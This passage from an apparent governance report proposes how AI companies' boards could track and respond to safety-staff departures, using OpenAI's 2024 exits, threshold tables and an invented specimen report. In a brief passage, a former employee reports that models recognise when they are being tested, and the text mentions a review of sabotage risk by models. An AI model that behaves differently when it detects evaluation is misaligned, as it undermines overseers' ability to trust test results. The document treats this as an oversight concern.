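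This is one side of a dispute, so the reason for his dismissal belongs in the disputed category. His account closely resembles Balesni's account of his own dismissal in 2026. Both men said they had removed sensitive details before sharing work with outsiders, and both had been in contact with board members. Two similar complaints more than two years apart would justify comparing the two personnel files, though they don't prove that either complaint is true.

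### Whether an alarm would have helped

For a team of 30 with a base rate of 12%, four departures in a quarter would be a false alarm only about once in 19 years. Whether an alarm at that level would have gone off in time in 2024 depends on who counted as safety staff:

| Who counts | Known departures, 1 April to 14 May | Date of the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 3 | After 14 May |
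| The same, plus governance researchers | 5 | 14 May |
| The same, plus people who had recently moved out of safety | 6 | April |

Either of the wider definitions would have triggered the alarm in the second quarter. The narrow one probably would have too, because it needed only one more departure by the end of June, and six researchers left at unknown dates between mid-May and late August.

The model definition of safety staff given earlier would have produced the first row. It omits research on governance and on how ready a company is for more capable models, so it would have excluded O'Keefe, Kokotajlo, Brundage and probably much of Brundage's team. Kokotajlo would have appeared only in the separate count of other employees who leave over a safety concern. A company that adopts the definition should add both kinds of research to its list of activities.

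If governance researchers are counted, the fourth departure came on 14 May. Hetzner's article on whether OpenAI was losing its safety team appeared the next morning, so the board would have had less than a day's warning before it. Counting Izmailov, who had recently worked on safety, would have moved the alarm to April, at least two weeks before the article. This assumes that OpenAI dismissed him and Aschenbrenner in April, when the news came out.

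Directors would have gained those two weeks only if someone had told them about the fourth departure immediately. A quarterly report would have reached them in July, at least six weeks after the press reported the story.

An alarm set at four departures would also have been useless for OpenAI's safety staff as a whole. Superalignment and Safety Systems had roughly 100 people between them, and at a base rate of 12%, a group that size loses four or more people in 35% of ordinary quarters. To keep false alarms as rare as in the team of 30, the company would have had to set the alarm at eight, and the known departures up to mid-May would not have reached that level. But Superalignment had lost three of its roughly 20 people, including both leaders, which would happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. A company therefore needs figures for each safety team as well as the total.

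The board could have noticed Aschenbrenner's case without a departure rate. If his account is correct, at least two directors had received his security memo before OpenAI fired him. They could have asked for the written warning and the reasons for the dismissal as soon as they heard he had been fired.

If an alarm in late April had led to an inquiry, directors could have interviewed Leike while he still worked at OpenAI and compared the computing power his team had requested with what it received. The public first heard about the shortage from Leike in May, and the 1% to 2% figure did not appear until 2026. The inquiry would also have been under way in the days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, when, according to Meyer's sources, staff had only nine days to test the model's safety. An inquiry into the departures might have discovered the short testing period, although there is no evidence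 that the departures caused it.

More information might not have changed the board's decisions. Brundage wrote that, while still on staff, he had told executives and directors a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where it fell short.

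## Setting thresholds and reporting to the board

Directors need a regular report to see trends, but the OpenAI departures of 2024 suggest they also need someone to tell them within days when a senior person resigns or a team closes. The board should decide beforehand who has to do what in both cases.

### Who compiles, checks and receives the figures

Someone in the personnel department should compile the figures. This person should not report to the head of safety or the head of research, since high attrition reflects badly on both. The head of safety can attach a written comment but can't change the figures.

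Internal auditors can then check the figures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who independently examine a company's governance and controls and report directly to the board. Their audits would cover everything from model tests to release decisions. Departure figures are among the easier things to audit, because an auditor needs only payroll records, job labels and some interviews.

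Suppose the annual report lists 13 departures from safety work. The auditor takes the staff list from the start of the year, adds everyone who joined during it, and finds that 15 of these people have left the company. Of the two missing from the report, one had moved to a product team in February and resigned in November. The other belongs in the count, because they became a "product engineer" only on paper, a week before resigning.

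The interviews are needed because records contain only what the company wrote down. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who see only policies and procedures can confirm that a rule exists, but not whether anyone follows it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor of departure figures should likewise ask a few leavers and their colleagues what work the leavers actually did.

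A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues think an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists offers the best balance. That would work well for auditing departures, since an employee could handle the personnel files while an outsider interviewed people who no longer trust the company. A young AI company without an audit department could start with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024. Auditors who used to work in the safety team should not audit its figures for about a year after leaving it.

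The report should go to a board committee that has no executives on it. At OpenAI, the obvious choice is the Safety and Security Committee. The choice is less obvious at Anthropic because its president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. The filing also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company". Under Nasdaq's rules, such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, but it must still have an independent audit committee, which it has up to a year after listing to complete. That committee could receive the departure figures if no safety committee is free of executives.

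Quarterly reports are frequent enough to show trends. Magic, a coding-model developer whose framework Stelling and colleagues scored, already promises its board a quarterly report on how its AI systems perform on benchmarks, and a company could add departures to a similar report. A full audit every quarter would be excessive. Gomez and colleagues describe annual audits as the norm for high-risk areas and warn that more frequent ones take staff away from safety work, which would be hard on a team that has just lost people. Between audits, someone can check the departure count against payroll in an afternoon.

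### Choosing what should trigger a response

A board can respond to a count of departures, to a single event such as the resignation of the head of safety, or to a complaint that recurs in exit interviews.

Departure counts work poorly on their own in a small team, because a low threshold gives false alarms and a high one misses real changes. A company can reduce this problem by setting two thresholds with different responses. Three departures in a quarter from a team of 30 would happen by chance about once in four years, which is tolerable if the response is three phone calls. An audit takes weeks, so it should require stronger evidence.

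Event triggers suit a small team better. A board can ask why a safety team was closed without first calculating whether the closure is statistically unusual. They can also give earlier warning. If OpenAI's board had required a review whenever the company dismissed someone who had raised a safety concern, Aschenbrenner's dismissal would have triggered one by 12 April 2024. The count of departures among technical and governance staff did not reach four until 14 May.

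The drawback is that events often have innocent explanations. OpenAI's directors would have had at least six to look into in 2024: Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, the closure of Superalignment, Mądry's reassignment, the closure of AGI Readiness and Weng's resignation. Weng, for example, seems to have left mainly because she wanted a change. But six sets of conversations in a year is not much work for a board committee.

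A company should report a departure to its board on the day the person gives notice. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on July 9 that OpenAI said one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. That left directors about two weeks to talk to the executive while they still had access to company documents.

Event triggers miss a slow loss of junior staff. If ten junior researchers leave one at a time over two years, there may never be a dramatic event. The running total of excess departures can catch this, so a small team should use it alongside the event triggers.

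Recurring complaints in exit interviews are the most useful to directors because they show what to check. They are also rare, and two departing employees who are friends may have agreed on the same account. Since the notes are confidential, the independent director who reads them has to watch for repetition. A claim about a particular test doesn't need to be repeated if records can confirm it.

For a team of about 30 with a base rate of 12% a year, the triggers might be:

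| Trigger | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three departures in a quarter | An independent director calls each leaver | Two weeks |
| Four departures in a quarter, or a running total of 3 | Internal audit examines workloads and test records, and interviews remaining staff | Eight weeks |
| The head of safety or someone in a critical role gives notice | A director meets the person, and management names who will take over each task | Before the last day |
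| A safety team closes | Management accounts for every person and task, and internal audit checks again six months later | 30 days |
| Management wants to dismiss someone who raised a safety concern in the past two years | Independent directors examine the reasons | Before the dismissal |
| Two leavers in a year describe the same safety failing | Internal audit examines the relevant records | Eight weeks |
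| The evidence implicates a director or senior executive, or management withholds records | The committee hires an outside reviewer | Appointment within 30 days |

The eight-week limit comes from Gomez and colleagues, who describe rapid audits that take six to eight weeks and reach more limited conclusions than full audits. An urgent finding, such as a missing test for a model about to launch, should go to the committee the same day.

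Directors need to hear about a dismissal before it happens because reversing one is difficult. If management fears a leak, it can suspend the person's access but keep them on full pay while directors review the evidence. Raising a concern should not protect anyone who has stolen secrets, but it justifies having someone other than the criticised manager examine the case.

An outside reviewer may not need to see the company's most sensitive material. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from written answers, interviews and a checklist, and identified where the evidence was strong or limited. A reviewer of departures could examine test schedules and release decisions in the same way.

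The committee should also record its reasons whenever it decides not to respond, and should never raise a threshold in a quarter when the company has crossed it.

### What a director can learn from one call

Jacob Coxon was not on Anthropic's safety staff, but a director could still have learned a lot by calling him after he resigned. He told Mills that models recognising when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". After hearing this, a director could ask which results for the next release came from tests the model had recognised, and whether the people approving the release knew that.

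Coxon also described a sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. This is an opinion about colleagues' motives, so a director can't confirm it from records. But Coxon might remember a particular meeting where someone cited a rival's progress as a reason to do less checking, and the director could ask others who were there.

Calling one former employee may also lead directors to people who stayed, such as Evan Hubinger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. He could tell directors what a plan for aligning superintelligence would require and whether the company had refused anything he asked for.

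### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented developer with three safety teams and a base departure rate of 12% a year. It should fit on one page.

*Safety staffing report, July to September 2027. The personnel department compiled these figures on 8 October, and internal audit checked them against payroll on 12 October.*

| Group | Average staff | Departures | Expected | Rate per year | Plausible range |
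|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 30 | 3 | 0.9 | 40% | 8–117% |
| Alignment research | 40 | 1 | 1.2 | 10% | 0–56% |
| Monitoring and misuse | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 13% | 0–74% |
| All safety staff | 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 20% | 6–47% |
| All safety staff, past 12 months | 75 | 13 | 9.0 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Research engineers, past 12 months | 600 | 78 | 72 | 13% | 10–16% |

| Critical role | Status | Who could take over |
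|---|---|---|
| Head of biological testing | Vacant for 11 weeks | A deputy who has run the test once |
| Engineer for sabotage tests | Leaves on 30 October | Nobody |
| Six other roles | Filled | Trained deputies for four of the six |

| Other figures | |
|---|---|
| Type of departure | 4 resignations, 1 dismissal |
| Transfers out of safety work | 2 |
| Staff absent for more than 90 days | 1 |
| Experience lost in the past 12 months | 31% |
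| Running total for model testing | 2.25 (threshold 3) |
| Staff receiving retention payments | 9, including 7 in model testing; all payments end on 31 December |
| Leavers interviewed | 4 of 5 |
| Leavers who signed a non-disparagement agreement | 0 |
| Leavers from other departments who cited safety, past 12 months | 6 |
| Safety tests planned for the quarter | 17, of which 14 finished on time, 2 were shorter than planned and 1 is unfinished |

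| Reasons for leaving, July 2025 to June 2027 | Leavers (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Pay or a rival's offer | 8 |
| Burnout | 6 |
| Disagreement on strategy or loss of trust in safety decisions | 5 |
| Unknown | 4 |

*Some people gave several reasons. Between 28% and 50% left at least partly over strategy or trust, depending on the four unknowns.*

*Responses: model testing reached three departures on 9 September. An independent director has spoken to two of the three leavers, and the third declined.*

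The 40% rate for model testing comes from only three departures, so it is less alarming than it looks. The plausible range, a 95% confidence interval, runs from well below the base rate to above 100%. A rate can exceed 100% because replacements may leave too. At least one of the three teams would lose three or more people by chance in about 23% of ordinary quarters.

The reported reasons for leaving stop at June to protect the anonymity of the five most recent leavers. Their answers will go into the next table once there are enough to combine.

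The critical roles deserve more of the committee's time than the attrition rate, since nobody will be able to run the sabotage tests after 30 October. Directors could ask:

- Does any model due for release before January need a sabotage test, and will management delay it if nobody can run one?
- Who decided to shorten the two tests, and had the people who left usually run them?
- How many of the seven testers on retention payments expect to stay beyond 31 December?
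- Did the three leavers have a common reason, as far as the director who called them can say without identifying anyone?
- Did the two people who transferred ask to move, and who does their old work?

Management should answer the question about upcoming releases immediately. It can answer the others in writing within two weeks, and the committee can compare those answers with the next report.

### How managers can distort the figures

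Once a manager's bonus or reputation depends on attrition, the figure becomes less reliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value when people start treating it as a target. The board can remove much of the temptation to distort the safety attrition rate by not linking anyone's pay to it. Managers will still want to look good, though, so each likely distortion needs its own check.

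Relabelling staff can lower the reported departure rate. Suppose six people leave a team that averages 30, a rate of 20%. If the manager had reclassified two of them as product engineers in January, the rate would be four out of 28, or 14%. The rule against changing labels after someone gives notice would not prevent this. Auditors should compare a sample of labels with project records and add back anyone whose work did not change.

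A manager can move an unhappy researcher to another department, where a resignation will count against someone else's team. Tracking people for a year after they transfer will reveal this. Directors can also add transfers to resignations. A team of 30 that has lost two people to resignation and seven to transfers has lost 30% of its staff, although its attrition rate is only about 7%.

A retention payment that keeps a tester until a release is finished may be sensible, but it can hide a problem from the figures for a while. If four people want to leave in October and the company pays them to stay until the end of March, directors will see no departures for two quarters and then four at once. The report should state how many people are receiving these payments and when the payments end. The interviewer can also ask recipients the exit questions before they leave.

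A manager might pressure someone not to leave by hinting at a poor reference or reminding them that their work visa depends on the job. Employees should have written terms for their equity and references, and the name of an independent director they can contact. The exit interviewer can ask whether anyone tried to persuade the person to stay, and how. If the typical time between deciding to leave and giving notice grows from two months to six, and share sales and vesting dates don't fully explain the increase, directors should find out why.

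A manager with an attrition target may keep a tester whose results are unreliable. Excluding dismissals for poor performance from the target would help, but it would also tempt managers to record resignations as dismissals. The company can deal with both problems by asking everyone who leaves to confirm how they left and having someone outside the team repeat a sample of its tests. The board's total should include dismissals whether or not the manager's target does.

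Managers can also reduce vacancies by abolishing empty posts and saying that AI now does the work, which will sometimes be true. According to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026), Anthropic said junior staff had fallen from 21% to 14% of its technical departments since early 2025, as AI agents worked more hours. The report should therefore list abolished safety posts and say who or what now does each task. If an AI agent runs a test, directors should ask which person checks the result.

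### When hardly anyone leaves

At an annual base rate of 12%, a team of 30 would go a year without a departure only about 3% of the time. Such a year may mean that the team is content, that people are afraid to leave, are waiting for money, or have nowhere else to go, or that the critics all left the year before.

The board should therefore also set a lower threshold, such as no departures for 12 months. The response can be modest. An independent director could talk privately with five randomly chosen team members, and the company could run an anonymous survey asking whether staff expect to be there in a year and would feel safe objecting to a release. Directors should also check how many safety concerns staff raised during the year, because a testing team with no departures and no concerns would be more worrying than one that lost three people and argued constantly.

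Anthropic's board may soon have to interpret departures during an unusual period. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and that day Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many staff would leave. EconoTimes reported that the investor Paul Kedrosky has argued that early employees may be in a very different financial position from recent ones, who received stock at much higher prices. Before staff can first sell their shares, the board could record how many departures it expects from each group. Otherwise management can attribute any number of departures to the listing.

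### Whether to publish the figures

US law gives listed companies a good deal of choice in what they disclose about staff turnover. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2020, a listed company must describe its workforce where this is material (important to a reasonable investor), including the number of employees and any workforce measures that management focuses on in running the business. The rule gives retention as an example of what these measures could cover, but does not define a turnover rate or require one.

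If a board adopts safety attrition as a key risk indicator, the figure is more likely to count as a measure the company focuses on, which the company might then have to disclose. This gives boards an awkward incentive not to adopt it. The company could argue that 100 people out of several thousand are not material to the business as a whole, but this would be harder to argue for a developer that needs its safety team's approval to release a product.

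The same rule applies to prospectuses. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before trading began. As Human Resources Director reported, Anthropic warned in the October filing that it was "highly dependent on the continued service of" its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees, and that losing its culture as it grew could harm the business. Investors can learn from such a warning that departures would matter, but to judge whether the risk is growing, they would need a turnover rate for the same groups over several years.

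Outsiders already publish estimates of retention, and a company can't stop them, but these estimates can be rough. SignalFire's 80% retention rate for Anthropic covered only people hired between 2021 and early 2023 (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). Anthropic was far smaller then, so the figure is weak evidence of retention among people hired since. Figures from the company itself would be more accurate, and employees who knew how many colleagues had left could challenge false ones.

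Publication would also let developers compare their figures. A single developer will never have enough departures and serious failures to learn how the two are related, but a dozen using the same definitions might learn something about how departures relate to unfinished tests. Some investors would probably welcome the figures. *Human Resources Director* reported that Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller responsible for public pension money, wrote to Anthropic in October asking it to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance.

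The case for confidentiality is strongest for detailed exit data. Criminals could use a published list of vacant roles to work out which safeguards might be weak, and rivals' recruiters could use it to find overworked teams. Reasons for leaving could identify people in a small team. Publication would also give executives a stronger motive to distort the figures, because a bad quarter might lower the share price. Recruiters have less to gain from a company-wide total, since they can already see where people move. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

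A reasonable compromise is to publish combined figures for all safety staff once a year and keep the quarterly report confidential. The hypothetical developer would disclose 13 departures from an average of 75 people, a rate of 17% with a plausible range of 9–30%. It would also disclose its definition of safety staff, the number of transfers, any team closures, and how many leavers had signed a non-disparagement agreement. A developer with only 15 safety staff could publish a three-year total to protect individuals. Companies should commit at the start to publishing for several years, because otherwise they may stop when the figures get worse.

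Publishing would give Anthropic's ordinary shareholders information but little power to act on it. Under Anthropic's prospectus, a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes for the rest. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so a fall in its share price should not trouble them. They could receive the full quarterly report in confidence and use it when deciding whether to keep the directors they chose.
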